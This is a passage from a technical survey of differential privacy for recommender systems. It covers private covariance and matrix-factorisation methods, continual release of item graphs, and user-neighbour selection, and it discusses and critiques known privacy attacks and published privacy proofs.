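The guarantee protects individual ratings rather than a user's whole record. An average user in the data had about 208 ratings, so the group privacy rule raises ε from 0.8 to about 170 for the full set. The corresponding δ exceeds 1 before the number of ratings reaches 20, so the rule gives the average user's record no guarantee.

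Calculating the loss directly gives a lower figure. Because of the weights, a whole row with c ratings adds at most B²√c to the covariance matrix. For 208 ratings, this is 14.4B², only 3.8 times the limit for a single rating. The person's effect on the list of film totals is about 14 times that of one rating, and only the effect on the overall total is 208 times as large. The true loss for an average user is therefore far below 170. But it depends on how the designers divide θ among the measurements, and it grows with the number of ratings, so no single figure applies to every user.

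Mironov and McSherry also describe a stronger variant that hides all of a person's ratings instead of a single one, by further reducing the weight of active users. For the covariance matrix, it is enough to divide each person's contribution by their number of ratings instead of its square root. A person's ratings then add at most B² in total, however many films they rated, and similar weights can limit their effect on the averages. The conference paper does not include results for this variant, so the match with Cinematch that it reports is evidence only about rating-level privacy.

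Even at rating level, the noise hides much of the detail about rare films. If all of θ = 0.15 went to the covariance matrix, the noise on each entry would have a standard deviation of about 26B². Ten thousand average users who rated the same two films could add at most about 690B² to the entry for that pair, but 100 such users could add only about 7B². The method is therefore least able to preserve the links between rare films, which exposed people most in the 2011 experiments.

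### Later methods for private covariances

Dwork, Talwar and colleagues generalized the basic approach in 2014 as "Analyze Gauss", which adds Gaussian noise to every entry of a covariance matrix. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) restates it for records of any size, with a noise standard deviation of 6√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/(nε) for n records. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n because a covariance is an average, so each person contributes less to it as n grows.

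That version first divides every record by the largest norm in the dataset. This is risky because one extreme record can change the divisor for all the others, and noise proportional to 1/n does not hide that change. A limit chosen in advance, like Mironov and McSherry's B, avoids the problem.

*On Purely Private Covariance Estimation* (2025) studies noise that satisfies pure differential privacy (δ = 0) and proves tighter limits on the error. It calls the gap between pure and approximate privacy for this task "surprisingly stark". It also notes that ordinary training algorithms can use a private covariance matrix unchanged, in place of the real one.

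All these methods add noise to the whole matrix, including entries that hardly matter. In *Private Adaptive Covariance Estimation via Gaussian Graphical Models*, Ferrando, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) measure only the most informative entries. If every variable lies between −B and B, replacing one of n records changes a single entry by at most 2B²/n, but can change the full matrix of d variables by √2·dB²/n. Measuring a single entry therefore requires less noise by a factor of d/√2.

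Their program, PACE-GGM, starts by measuring each variable's variance and assuming that all the covariances are zero. It then picks an entry through a differentially private random choice that favours large errors in this estimate. It measures that entry with Gaussian noise, fills in the rest of the matrix with the least structured pattern that fits the measurements so far, and repeats the process with another entry. If a new measurement changes the estimate by less than the noise would be expected to, the program switches to fewer, more precise measurements.

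The result is also a relationship graph. Any pair the program has not measured gets a zero in the precision matrix, apart from small numerical errors, and therefore has no direct link. But a missing link does not necessarily mean two variables are unrelated, because the program may have run out of budget before measuring them. On a crime dataset with 102 variables, it measured about eight pairs at the strictest setting and 255 at the loosest. These settings correspond to an ε of about 0.07 and 31 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

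Ferrando and colleagues tested the program on 14 datasets with between 6 and 260 variables. It was generally more accurate than adding noise to everything, and its advantage grew with the number of variables. With 260 variables, it measured only 39 of more than 33,000 pairs even at the loosest setting. None of the datasets contained ratings.

Measuring entries one at a time would probably help less with a ratings matrix. Ferrando and colleagues note that this method helps little when few of a record's values can be large at once, and most people have rated only a tiny part of the catalogue. If nobody has more than 200 ratings, the sensitivity of the full matrix is about 283B²/n, however many films there are. Measuring single entries reaches the same level of noise after 20,000 measurements. In the Netflix data, the initial variances would take up 17,770 of these, leaving about 2,000 for the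 158 million pairs of films. An item graph that lists neighbours for every film needs far more measurements than that.

Recent item-based recommenders can also use a private item matrix. *Discovering Topics from Linear Autoencoders* (2026) describes a family of them that calculate their weights directly from the co-counts. The best known is EASE, which often does better than deep learning, according to *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025). Let G be the matrix of co-counts, with each film's audience size on the diagonal, and let P be the inverse of G + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that keeps the weights small. When EASE predicts interest in film j, it gives film i the weight −Pᵢⱼ/Pⱼⱼ. To score a film for a user, EASE adds up the weights from the films in that user's history.

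EASE uses other users' data only through G, so a company could add noise to G once and derive the whole recommender from it, but inverting the noisy matrix is difficult. Random noise with standard deviation σ can shift the eigenvalues of a d × d matrix by about 2σ√d. With σ = 68, from the table above, and 17,770 films, the shift is about 18,000. Unless λ is at least that large, the noise can turn small positive eigenvalues negative and make the weights meaningless. But the average film in the Netflix data has only about 5,600 ratings, so such a λ would push the weights of most films close to zero. Person-level noise would require a λ ten times as large. Cleaning the matrix before inverting it, as Mironov and McSherry did, should help, but experiments would have to show how much.

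### Matrix factorisation and person-level privacy

Matrix factorisation avoids the table of pairs. It gives each user and each film a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. All users share the film embeddings, so these need noise. The user embeddings do not need it, for the same reason as in the second phase of Mironov and McSherry's recommender. Researchers now call this arrangement joint differential privacy.

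Some later methods still protect only one rating. *Privacy-Preserving Matrix Factorization for Recommendation Systems using Gaussian Mechanism* (2023) adds noise at every training step and defines neighbouring datasets as differing in a single rating. *Differentially private and decentralized randomized power method* (2024) finds the main patterns in an item-item matrix by repeatedly multiplying it by a set of vectors and adding noise each time. It hides one link between a user and an item, but treats the number of users linked to each item as public, so its ε does not cover what those counts reveal.

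*Fast Differentially Private Matrix Factorization* (2015) aimed to hide all of a person's data. Its method draws the embeddings at random from a probability distribution fitted to the data, and relies on that randomness for privacy. In practice, the program can only approximate the distribution. Jain, Thakkar and Thakurta (2017) left the method out of their tests in *Differentially Private Matrix Completion Revisited* because they could not establish its exact ε and δ.

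Jain and colleagues proposed an algorithm that builds its predictions one simple pattern at a time, so each step needs little noise. They tested it with person-level privacy on several datasets, including the 400 most-rated films in the Netflix data, with at most 80 ratings per user for training. It was almost always clearly more accurate than Mironov and McSherry's SVD method. In *Private Alternating Least Squares*, Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021) reported that the SVD method did worse than predicting the same average rating for everything on the 400 most popular films in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings.

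The comparison may have been too harsh on the 2009 method, which appears to fail under person-level privacy. Jain and colleagues say only that they chose its ε "appropriately". Elsewhere they divide a person-level ε of 5 by 80 ratings and call the result, 0.0625, the equivalent for one rating. Group privacy does not justify that division, because a person-level guarantee allows a single rating to use up the whole ε. If they set the noise for the SVD method by the same division, they made it 80 times as large as the noise needed to protect one rating. For the covariance matrix, the weights mean that 2.3 times would have been enough.

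They also analysed a simplified SVD method of their own and found two sources of error. One is the noise, whose effect shrinks as more users join. The other is the missing ratings. In the case they worked through, the error from missing ratings depends only on the number of films, so predictions can remain inaccurate even with enough users to make the noise harmless.

Chien and colleagues obtained much better person-level results with a method called DPALS, which repeats three steps:

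1. Calculate each user's embedding from that user's own ratings and the current film embeddings, without noise, and clip it to a fixed length.
2. For each film, add up two quantities over the people who rated it: the products of the entries in each person's embedding, and the embedding multiplied by the person's rating. Add Gaussian noise to both sums.
3. Calculate the film's new embedding from its noisy sums.

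With this method, a person with 50 films affects 50 sums, one per film, instead of 1,225 co-counts. Since Gaussian noise scales with the square root of these numbers, it can be about five times smaller relative to one person's contribution. The method also saves privacy budget because it needs few rounds. On MovieLens it used one to three, compared with 15 for the non-private version.

Rare films remained a problem because their sums are small and the noise is the same for every film. Poor embeddings for rare films also made the users' embeddings worse, which in turn harmed the embeddings of other films. Chien and colleagues therefore trained only on the more popular films and predicted each user's average rating for the rest. When they limited how much of a user's data to use, they kept the least popular of the films still in training, which spread the data more evenly. To preserve the privacy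 guarantee, they based this choice on noisy counts and included the privacy loss from those counts in ε.

They measured RMSE on MovieLens 10M, with about 70,000 users and 10,700 films. On MovieLens 20M, with about 137,000 users and 20,100 films, they measured how many of a user's hidden films appeared among 20 recommendations:

| Person-level ε | RMSE, 10M | Films used in training | Hidden films found, 20M | Films used in training |
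|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.940 | 5% | 31.2% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.873 | 40% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.853 | 50% | 33.7% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.837 | 60% | 34.4% | 5% |
| No privacy | 0.785 | 100% | 36.0% | 100% |

The recommendations on MovieLens 20M lost little quality even at ε = 1, while the predicted ratings on MovieLens 10M became much less accurate. Part of this loss in accuracy came from capping each user at 50 ratings. Without any noise, the cap raised the RMSE from 0.785 to 0.812, which is about 40% of the total increase at ε = 10.

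The privacy figures somewhat overstate the protection. Chien and colleagues tried many settings on the data and reported the best, but did not include the privacy lost in that search in ε. For MovieLens 20M, they also set δ to one over the number of users, well above what Karmitsa and colleagues recommend.

*Multi-Task Differential Privacy Under Distribution Skew* (2023) continues this work and adds a dataset of 571,000 listeners and 41,000 songs, though the researchers could tune only smaller embeddings on it. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025) compares noise added during training with noise added to each person's data beforehand, across four kinds of recommender. It argues that matrix factorisation is more fragile under noise than deep neural networks because it stores what it learns in only a few dimensions.

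A company can also build an item graph from private film embeddings by linking the films whose embeddings are most similar, and the person-level guarantee still holds. But the graph would cover only the films used in training. At ε = 1, the best model for MovieLens 20M used about 1,000 of the 20,100 films, so the other 19,100 or so would have no links.

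## Publishing an updated graph again and again

An item graph goes out of date as soon as people watch something new, and each refreshed version uses most of the same ratings. Suppose a streaming service publishes a graph every day with a rating-level guarantee of ε = 0.1. If Ann rates a film on 1 January, her rating affects all 365 graphs that year. Adding the daily values gives a total of ε = 36.5, which puts no useful limit on what an observer can learn about that rating.

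Adding the same random number to the co-count of W and Z every day would make things worse, because anyone could subtract one day's figure from the next and see the exact change. The observers in the 2011 experiments were looking for such changes. Fresh noise each day hides the exact change, but when the true count hardly moves, an observer can average a year of daily figures and cut the error by a factor of 19.

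### Tighter totals

With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the advanced composition theorem reduces the year's total ε from 36.5 to 13.0. For Gaussian noise, analysts can calculate the total exactly, because 365 figures with independent noise reveal as much as one figure with noise √365 (about 19) times smaller. If each day's noise is just large enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the year's total ε is about 2.5 at the same δ. An observer who starts at even odds could then reach about 92% certainty. To keep the year's total at ε = 1, the service would need 365 times as much Laplace noise as for a single release, or about 19 times as much Gaussian noise.

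The total privacy loss also depends on how long a rating stays in the graph. With a 30-day window (Meta's system also uses only recent activity), one rating affects at most 30 daily graphs, so its total loss is at most 3 by simple addition, however many years the service runs. The total for a person who keeps watching films still grows, because new ratings replace the old ones.

### The tree counter

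*Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) and *Private and Continual Release of Statistics* (Chan, Shi and Song, 2010) independently introduced a better way to publish a running total, with one privacy guarantee for the whole sequence of outputs. The guarantee compares neighbouring histories, which differ in a single event, instead of neighbouring datasets. Dwork and colleagues used the example of a website where people check whether they have flu symptoms. They assumed that each person uses it once, so hiding one event is enough to hide the person.

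Henzinger and Safavi's *Securing Dynamic Data* compares the method with two simpler ones. A service could add fresh noise to every total, but an early event affects all later totals, so the noise must grow in proportion to the number of totals. Or it could add noise to each day's count of new events and sum the noisy counts. Each event then affects only one count, but the total's error grows with the square root of the number of days.

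The tree counter also keeps noisy counts for longer stretches of time. For eight days, it uses 15 counts:

| Length | Stretches with their own noisy count |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 days | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| 4 days | 1–4, 5–8 |
| 8 days | 1–8 |

When somebody watches a film on day 3, four counts each rise by one, with one count in each row covering day 3, days 3–4, days 1–4 and days 1–8. Each count therefore needs Laplace noise with a scale of 4/ε. To publish the total on day 7, the service adds the noisy counts for days 1–4, days 5–6 and day 7, so the result contains three noise terms instead of seven. On day 8 it needs only the count for days 1–8, which has one noise term. Doubling the period adds only one row, so the error grows slowly as the period gets longer.

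The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in one running total at ε = 1, with Laplace noise. For the first two methods it refers to the last release, and for the tree to the release that needs the most noise terms:

| Number of releases | Noise on every total | Noise on every new count | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| 365 (daily for a year) | 516 | 27 | 36 |
| 2,920 (every three hours for a year) | 4,130 | 76 | 56 |
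| 29,200 (every three hours for ten years) | 41,295 | 242 | 79 |

Over eight days, or even a year of daily totals, the tree is less accurate than adding noise to each new count. It becomes more accurate only after about 1,000 releases. With Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵, the tree is already more accurate after 365 releases, with an error of about 41, compared with 93 for either of the simpler methods.

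*The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves that no method can improve on the rate at which the tree's error grows. Under pure differential privacy, the largest error over n releases must grow at least as fast as (log n)². With a fixed ε and a small fixed δ above zero, it must grow at least as fast as (log n)^1.5. The tree achieves both rates. The proofs hold even for a program that sees the whole history in advance, so the error comes from publishing every total rather than from not knowing future data.

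The matrix mechanism can reduce the error further, by a constant factor. It includes the tree as a special case and correlates the noise across releases so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise. Fichtenberger, Henzinger and Upadhyay (2022) gave an explicit version for running totals, with exact constants in the error bound.

### One counter for each pair of films

In 2011, Calandrino and colleagues wrote that these tools "break down" for systems with a large "surface area", such as a site with a similarity list for every item. They called designing a differentially private online recommender an open problem. They gave no figures for their objection to these tools, but we can work some out using the tree counter.

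Netflix's 17,770 films form about 158 million pairs, and each pair needs its own tree. As with a single release, the noise on each count depends on how many counts one rating or one person can change (199 or 19,900 if nobody watches more than 200 films), not on the number of pairs. Each viewer adds to a pair's co-count only once, on the day when they have seen both films, so the trees can also hide a whole person. With Gaussian noise by the common rule, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for the entire year, the noise in each co-count has the following standard deviation:

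| Unit hidden | One release | 365 releases, fresh noise | 365 releases, tree (worst day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | 68 | 1,306 | 580 |
| One person | 683 | 13,057 | 5,799 |

The number of pairs matters when the service picks each film's neighbours. The service has to add noise even to pairs with no shared viewers, because if it published exact zeros, a change from zero would reveal that someone had now watched both films. Each film has 17,769 possible neighbours, and the largest of that many noise terms is typically about four standard deviations. On the worst day, a film with no real neighbours would therefore appear to share about 2,300 viewers with some other film under the rating-level guarantee, and about 23,000 under the person-level one. For comparison, the average film in the Netflix data has only about 5,600 ratings.

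So the objection holds for person-level privacy, where noise would fill the lists of all but the most popular films. It is too strong for rating-level privacy, where the links between popular films would remain after a year of daily updates.

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a program that adds less noise when little changes. It compares the current answer with the last published one, adding noise to the comparison, and publishes a new answer only if the gap is large. The noise then depends mainly on the number of updates instead of the number of days. The method suits quantities that move mostly in one direction, as co-counts do if nobody deletes ratings. Cosine similarities can rise or fall, so a service would have to track the co-counts and audience sizes and calculate the similarities from them. As with the trees, it would also have to account for every co-count that one rating can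 change.

### Private lists of items

A list of popular items is much easier to protect than a list of related ones. Chan and colleagues extended their counter to lists of top and "hot" items, which need one counter for each film instead of one for each pair. A new rating changes one count instead of up to 199. But these lists contain no relationships, so they can't replace "customers who bought this item also bought".

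Chen and colleagues protected related-items lists across updates by removing or demoting items that would reveal a purchase. They rejected differential privacy for this task because it does not limit every inference about a person, such as those drawn from general patterns. Their method limits what an observer can infer by comparing any two releases within an "attack window". They considered it unrealistic that an attacker would keep watching for several months or years, yet the 2011 experiments ran for four months on LibraryThing and six on Last.fm. A longer window would cover such attackers, but the program would have to check each new set of lists against more old ones. Finding the least damaging removals is NP-hard even for two releases, so the program finds only an approximate answer.

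### Covariances, graph statistics and online recommendations

The covariance matrix that Mironov and McSherry released once can also be published continually. *Continual Release Moment Estimation with Differential Privacy* (Kalinin, Upadhyay and Lampert, 2025) uses the matrix mechanism to publish a running average and a running covariance matrix together, with no more noise on the average than it would need alone. The error over the whole matrix grows in proportion to the number of columns, while the number of entries grows with the square of that number, so the error in a typical entry stays about the same as the catalogue grows.

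The guarantee from Kalinin and colleagues hides one data vector that arrives complete at a single time step, but a viewer's row of ratings fills up over months. If the service treated each day of a person's viewing as a separate vector, the matrix would miss every pair of films watched on different days, and the guarantee would hide only one day of that person's viewing. If the service waited for complete rows, the graph would leave out recent viewing. They tested the method on fitting normal distributions and on training an image classifier, neither of which has this problem.

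Most work on changing graphs concerns summary statistics. *Improved Accuracy for Private Continual Cardinality Estimation in Fully Dynamic Streams* (2026) covers the number of links at each node and the number of triangles, in graphs that can both gain and lose links. It protects one link, which affects the link counts of only two nodes. *Time-Aware Projections* (2024) protects a node with all its links, without the restrictions on the graph that earlier node-level methods needed to guarantee privacy. Fichtenberger and colleagues give error bounds for a synthetic graph that approximately preserves the total weight of links between any two parts of the network. None of these results applies directly to an item graph, where one rating can change thousands of links.

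The most direct response to the open problem of 2011 is a theoretical paper, *On Differentially Private Online Collaborative Recommendation Systems* (Gilbert, Liu and Yu, 2015). It models a news site over T rounds. In each round, a few new articles arrive, every voter votes for one, and the site recommends one to a reader, who reports whether they liked it. The privacy guarantee hides a voter's entire history from that reader.

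They prove that any recommender whose number of mistakes grows more slowly than T must have an ε of at least roughly (D + R + log T)/P. P is the number of the reader's peers, meaning voters who voted for at most R articles that the reader dislikes, and D is the number of rounds in which the reader likes more than one article. Their algorithm's ε is within a logarithmic factor of this limit, and its recommendations are close to the best possible. A site would gain little privacy by accepting worse recommendations, unless they were barely better than random.

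Doubling the number of peers halves the limit on ε, so the result is encouraging for large sites and readers with common tastes. But if a reader likes several articles in most rounds, their D grows over time, and so does the unavoidable privacy loss. Also, in the model, each reader gets a recommendation that only they see. If many readers pooled what they saw, or the site published lists for everyone, the losses would add up.

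Repeated publication also lets attackers react to what they see. An attacker with fake accounts could study today's lists before deciding what those accounts will watch tomorrow. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (2024) points out that when δ is above zero, some methods protect people against an attacker with a fixed plan but not against one who adapts. A service therefore needs a proof that covers adaptive attackers, such as the one Gilbert and colleagues give for their algorithm.

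### Changing graphs and false reports in the local model

In the local model, users must send new noisy reports whenever the graph changes. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to reduce this burden. Some methods update only the users or communities whose links have changed. Another divides the privacy budget according to how much the graph has changed since the last snapshot. In yet another, users send noisy link counts, randomised lists of their links and noisy counts of recent changes, and the server fits a statistical model to the whole sequence.

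Liu and colleagues attacked the third method with fake users who skip the noise and send whatever data they like. The server cannot easily detect them because honest users randomise their data before sending it. By default, 5% of users were fake and ε was 4. The most effective attack paired fake users and linked both members of each pair to the same targets. The attacks substantially distorted estimates such as how many links the targets had. Liu and colleagues also designed a schedule that sends more fake users to later snapshots, but their measure of damage favours this schedule because it gives those snapshots more weight.

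With randomised response, stronger privacy gives each false report more influence, because the server scales up all answers, including false ones, to correct for the noise. At ε = 1, a fake user who always answers "yes" counts for about 1.6 real users. If the service spreads ε = 4 for each answer evenly over 20 snapshots, each snapshot gets ε = 0.2, and the fake user counts for 5.5. A link between two films depends on two answers, so somebody who falsely reports having watched both counts for about 30 real viewers of both. In the central model, a fake account adds at most one to each co-count.

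### Budgets in deployed systems

Henzinger and Safavi report that real-world systems already use continual mechanisms, but they don't give the systems' privacy budgets. Google has used private continual counting to train a model that predicts the next word someone will type, but that model is not a relationship graph.

Apple's budget for collecting new keyboard words has a stated unit and period, ε = 16 per user per day, but it doesn't cover a relationship graph. Adding the daily budgets over 30 days gives a total of ε = 480.

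A shop that published an item graph could set a yearly privacy budget instead of a daily one, but it would need a new budget each year to keep updating the graph. If these budgets are simply added together, a customer who stayed for ten years would have a total ε ten times the stated one.

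## Graphs that link similar users

A recommendation from a user graph may depend on ten people or even one, whereas a link between two items combines the choices of everyone who picked both. To predict how Ann will rate a film, the system takes the k people most similar to her and averages their ratings of it, giving more weight to closer matches. With k = 10, each neighbour supplies about a tenth of the answer. If only one of the ten has seen an obscure film, a recommendation of that film comes from that person alone. *Personalized Social Recommendations* (Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma, 2011) gives the extreme case of somebody with a single friend. If the system recommends only what friends buy, its recommendations reveal that friend's entire shopping history.

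### Fake accounts that resemble the target

Calandrino and colleagues describe an attack that makes the target the only real neighbour of a fake account. The attacker knows some items in the target's record and creates k fake accounts that contain exactly those items. Each fake account has the other k − 1 among its k nearest neighbours, and the target is likely to fill the remaining place. If it does, any other item the system recommends to a fake account must come from the target's record.

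In the five-person table with k = 1, the attacker needs only one fake account that has watched W and X. Its nearest neighbour is Ann, and if she has also watched Z, the system recommends Z to the fake account. The attacker doesn't need to wait for the graph to change, so the attack can reveal choices that Ann made years ago.

The attack works only if the attacker knows the algorithm and k and can fill the fake accounts cheaply, which is easier with ratings than with purchases. The system must also choose neighbours before checking which of them have rated or bought a given item. Some systems instead look for the nearest users among those who have rated the item, so fake accounts that haven't rated it can't crowd out real users.

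The known items must also distinguish the target from other users. Calandrino and colleagues estimate that about eight items are enough for an average user in a dataset with hundreds of thousands of users, but this depends heavily on the similarity measure. If the target has 200 items and the attacker creates a fake account with the eight they know, the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.20. Another user with 20 items, including three of those eight, scores 0.24 and ranks above the target.

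Lu and Shen (2015), in *A Security-assured Accuracy-maximised Privacy Preserving Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithm*, tested the attack on MovieLens 100K, which has 943 users and 1,682 films. With k = 50 and eight known ratings, the system's predictions for the fake accounts matched the target's real ratings exactly. The test shows that the attack works on a small dataset, but gives little evidence about how it would perform on a site with millions of users.

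### Choosing neighbours at random

Adding noise to every similarity between users would bury the real values, because one new rating can change a person's similarity to almost everyone else. Several researchers have instead randomised the choice of neighbours, using the exponential mechanism that McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007. It gives every option a score and picks one at random, with probability proportional to

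e^(ε × score / 2Δ),

where Δ is the most that one change in the data can alter any score. Such a change can multiply an option's weight by at most e^(ε/2). It can also shift the sum of all the weights, by which the program divides, by at most the same factor. The probability of any choice therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

Here the score is a candidate's similarity to the person who receives the recommendation. Suppose Eve needs one neighbour, with ε = 1 and Δ = 1. Ann and Ben each have a similarity of 0.71 to her, and Cai and Dee each have 0. Ann and Ben each have a 29% chance of being picked, and Cai and Dee each have a 21% chance.

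That preference is too weak for a large site. A perfect match is only 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as a stranger. If a million users include 50 perfect matches and the rest are strangers, about one draw in 12,000 selects a perfect match. Drawing 50 neighbours separately requires dividing ε among the draws, which reduces a perfect match's advantage over a stranger to 1% or less.

In *Differential privacy for neighborhood-based collaborative filtering*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2013) tried to strengthen the preference by calculating Δ from the actual ratings. This weakens the guarantee, because Δ then depends on the private data. A journal version by Zhu, Ren and colleagues, *An effective privacy preserving algorithm for neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering*, also uses a margin around the similarity of the kth nearest neighbour. The program always takes candidates above the margin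 and never those below it.

Lu and Shen (2015), in *An Accuracy-Assured Privacy-Preserving Recommender System for Internet Commerce*, point out that this cut-off breaks differential privacy. One changed rating can move a candidate above the lower limit and raise that person's chance of selection from zero to a positive value, which is impossible under differential privacy with any finite ε. The margin also does little good in practice. For 943 users, k = 50, ε = 1 and Δ = 1, the formula gives a margin of about 2,300, although similarities range only from 0 to 1. The program has to cap the margin, and the lower limit then excludes nobody.

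Lu and Shen compared the methods on MovieLens 100K with k = 50 neighbours and ε = 1, where the privacy guarantee covers a single rating. The average error was 0.70 stars for ordinary nearest neighbours, 0.74 for their own method and 0.89 for the method with the margin. Their method sorts candidates by similarity into groups of 50, then takes 25 people from the first group, 13 from the second and so on, with the last neighbour coming from the groups not yet used.

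Giving every candidate some chance of selection isn't enough to preserve differential privacy, although they argue that it is. Suppose a changed rating moves Ann from the first group to the second and Ben from the second to the first. Before the change, the program could pick Ann and 24 others from the first group, without Ben. Afterwards it can't pick the same 25 people, because only 24 of them are still in the first group. The method therefore lowers the error without guaranteeing differential privacy.

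All these methods also use the chosen neighbours' exact ratings. In the five-person table, only Dee has watched Z, so recommending Z to anyone else shows that she watched it, even if the system chose her at random. As Machanavajjhala and colleagues note, a differentially private recommender must give every option some chance of being recommended, even a worthless one.

### Clustering users first

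Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private User-based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Based on K-means Clustering*, keep most strangers out of the draw. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the users into clusters with similar ratings.
2. Split or merge the recipient's cluster until it contains five to ten times as many people as the number of neighbours needed.
3. Use the exponential mechanism once to choose a whole set of neighbours, scoring each set by its members' total similarity to the recipient. (Strong negative correlations count as similarity too.)
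4. Predict ratings from the chosen neighbours' ratings.

Choosing the whole set at once works better than drawing neighbours one at a time. If one neighbour's ratings change, only one term in the total changes, by at most 1, so the program can use all of ε on a single draw. With 30 neighbours and ε = 1, a perfect match has up to about 1.65 times a stranger's odds of joining the set, compared with about 1.02 times if the program splits ε among 30 draws.

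The privacy unit is everything one user has rated. On MovieLens 100K at ε = 1, the recommendations were only slightly worse than without privacy and much better than those from a private method without clustering. Most of the gain over that method probably comes from the clustering, since odds of 1.65 to 1 are still a weak preference.

But the clustering step adds no noise. The privacy proof assumes that a person's ratings change only after the program has formed the clusters, but different ratings could put that person in another cluster, where they would have no chance of becoming the recipient's neighbour. The proof also treats the fourth step as harmless post-processing, although that step uses the raw ratings again. The stated ε therefore covers only the draw in the third step.

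### Noisy profile sketches

A system can also find neighbours without comparing exact records. It compresses each person's row into a short list of numbers, called a sketch, and adds noise to it. One way to build the sketch is to give every film a public list of m random signs, each +1 or −1. The first number in Ann's sketch is the sum of the first signs of all the films she has watched, divided by √m. The second number uses the second signs, and so on.

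The system compares two people by multiplying their sketches entry by entry and adding up the products. Each film they share adds exactly 1 to the sum, while the contributions from pairs of different films tend to cancel out. The sum therefore estimates how many films they have in common. One new film changes a sketch by exactly 1 in L2 norm, so ordinary Gaussian noise can hide the change.

A longer sketch makes the cancellation more reliable but adds more noise. Suppose two people have each watched 200 films from a catalogue of 10,000. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best sketch length is about 14 numbers, and the estimate of how many films they share has a standard error of about 105. Adding noise to every cell of their rows instead would give an error of about 1,400. The sketch is far more accurate but still nearly useless, since the two can share at most 200 films. At ε = 10, a sketch of 800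 numbers reduces the error to about 14 films, which is small enough to distinguish a pair who share 100 films from a pair who share 20.

These calculations are for the error in similarity. Measuring the resulting loss in recommendation quality would require a test on real ratings. The calculations are also for hiding one film, and hiding a person's whole row would require at least 14 times as much noise.

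Sketches help against fake accounts because the system adds the noise once and can then compare the sketch with any number of accounts without further loss of privacy, until the person watches something new and needs a new sketch. However, a sketch only helps to find neighbours. If the system then recommends films from the neighbours' exact records, it leaks private information in the same way as before.

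### Reusing a small set of neighbours

Müllner, Lex and colleagues (2022), in *ReuseKNN*, try to limit how many people the system draws on. An ordinary recommender may choose different neighbours for every film that Ann asks about. ReuseKNN prefers people who can help with many of her requests:

1. For each film, it considers everyone who has rated it and ranks them by their similarity to Ann.
2. It also ranks them by how reusable they are. One version measures the share of Ann's films that a candidate has also rated, and another favours candidates who have rated many popular films.
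3. It adds the two ranks and takes the ten best candidates.
4. It counts how often it has used each person's ratings. Once the count passes a threshold, it applies randomised response to that person's ratings, keeping the real one with probability 75% and otherwise drawing a rating at random.

The table shows results for the version that uses the share of Ann's films. The errors are in stars, except for Last.fm, where ratings run from 1 to 1,000:

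| Dataset | People above the threshold, ordinary method | People above it, ReuseKNN | Error without privacy | Error with noise for everyone | Error with ReuseKNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 80% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Douban | 97% | 37% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Ciao | 8% | 8% | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Goodreads | 65% | 41% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Last.fm | 100% | 80% | 47 | 128 | 115 |

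On MovieLens 1M, ReuseKNN with noise was slightly more accurate than the ordinary method without privacy protection. Choosing reusable neighbours also improved the predictions when there was no noise, so the noise may still have reduced accuracy.

Protecting only heavily used neighbours is a heuristic and falls short of differential privacy, which has to cover every use of a person's ratings, including the first. On MovieLens 1M, the system uses a person's exact ratings about 93 times before it adds any noise, and the average user has only 166 ratings. An attacker who targets one person with requests could therefore learn more than half of an average user's exact ratings.

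Müllner and colleagues calculate ε by averaging over the exact and noisy uses of a person's ratings, which hides this problem. By their formula, ε is about 1.9 for someone whose ratings the system has used 200 times and about 1.2 for someone whose ratings it has used 1,000 times. More use appears to improve privacy, although the system has used 93 exact ratings in both cases. An exact rating has no finite ε, and adding noise to other ratings later cannot change that.

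Even the noisy ratings have weaker protection than stated. Müllner and colleagues give ε as ln 3, or 1.1, by comparing the chance that the system uses the real rating with the chance that it uses a random one. The definition of differential privacy instead compares how likely two different true ratings are to produce the same output. With five possible values, a true rating of five stars produces a five 80% of the time, while any other true rating produces a five 5% of the time. The ratio is 16, so ε is about 2.8. With 1,000 possible values, ε is about 8. The noise also hides only how somebody rated a film, because the system still uses exact records of who rated it.

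ReuseKNN reduces routine exposure, cutting the average number of exact uses per person on MovieLens 1M from 331 to 35. This helps people who aren't specifically targeted, but it guarantees no protection to those who are. Adding noise for everyone from the first use would at least give each rating's value a finite ε for a single use, and it raised the error by only 0.03 stars on the same dataset.

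### The lower bound for people with few links

Machanavajjhala and colleagues asked how accurate any private method could be. In their model, a system recommends one person or product to a user on the basis of a graph alone, and it must hide any single link with pure differential privacy. The result rests on four premises:

- The value of a candidate depends on its position in the graph, regardless of its name.
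- A small number of candidates hold much of the total value.
- The system is more likely to recommend a better candidate than a worse one.
- Every link is sensitive.

Suppose a network has a million people, and the best new contact for Fay is whoever shares the most friends with her. She has ten friends and 100 good candidates. An accurate system must usually recommend one of the 100, so it must recommend at least one of the other people with a probability of no more than about one in a million. At most 12 new links would make that person the best candidate: one to each of Fay's ten friends, and two that connect the person to Fay through somebody else. An accurate system would then have to recommend that person fairly often. Under differential privacy, each new link can multiply the probability by at most e^ε, so if ε is small, 12 links cannot raise it that much.

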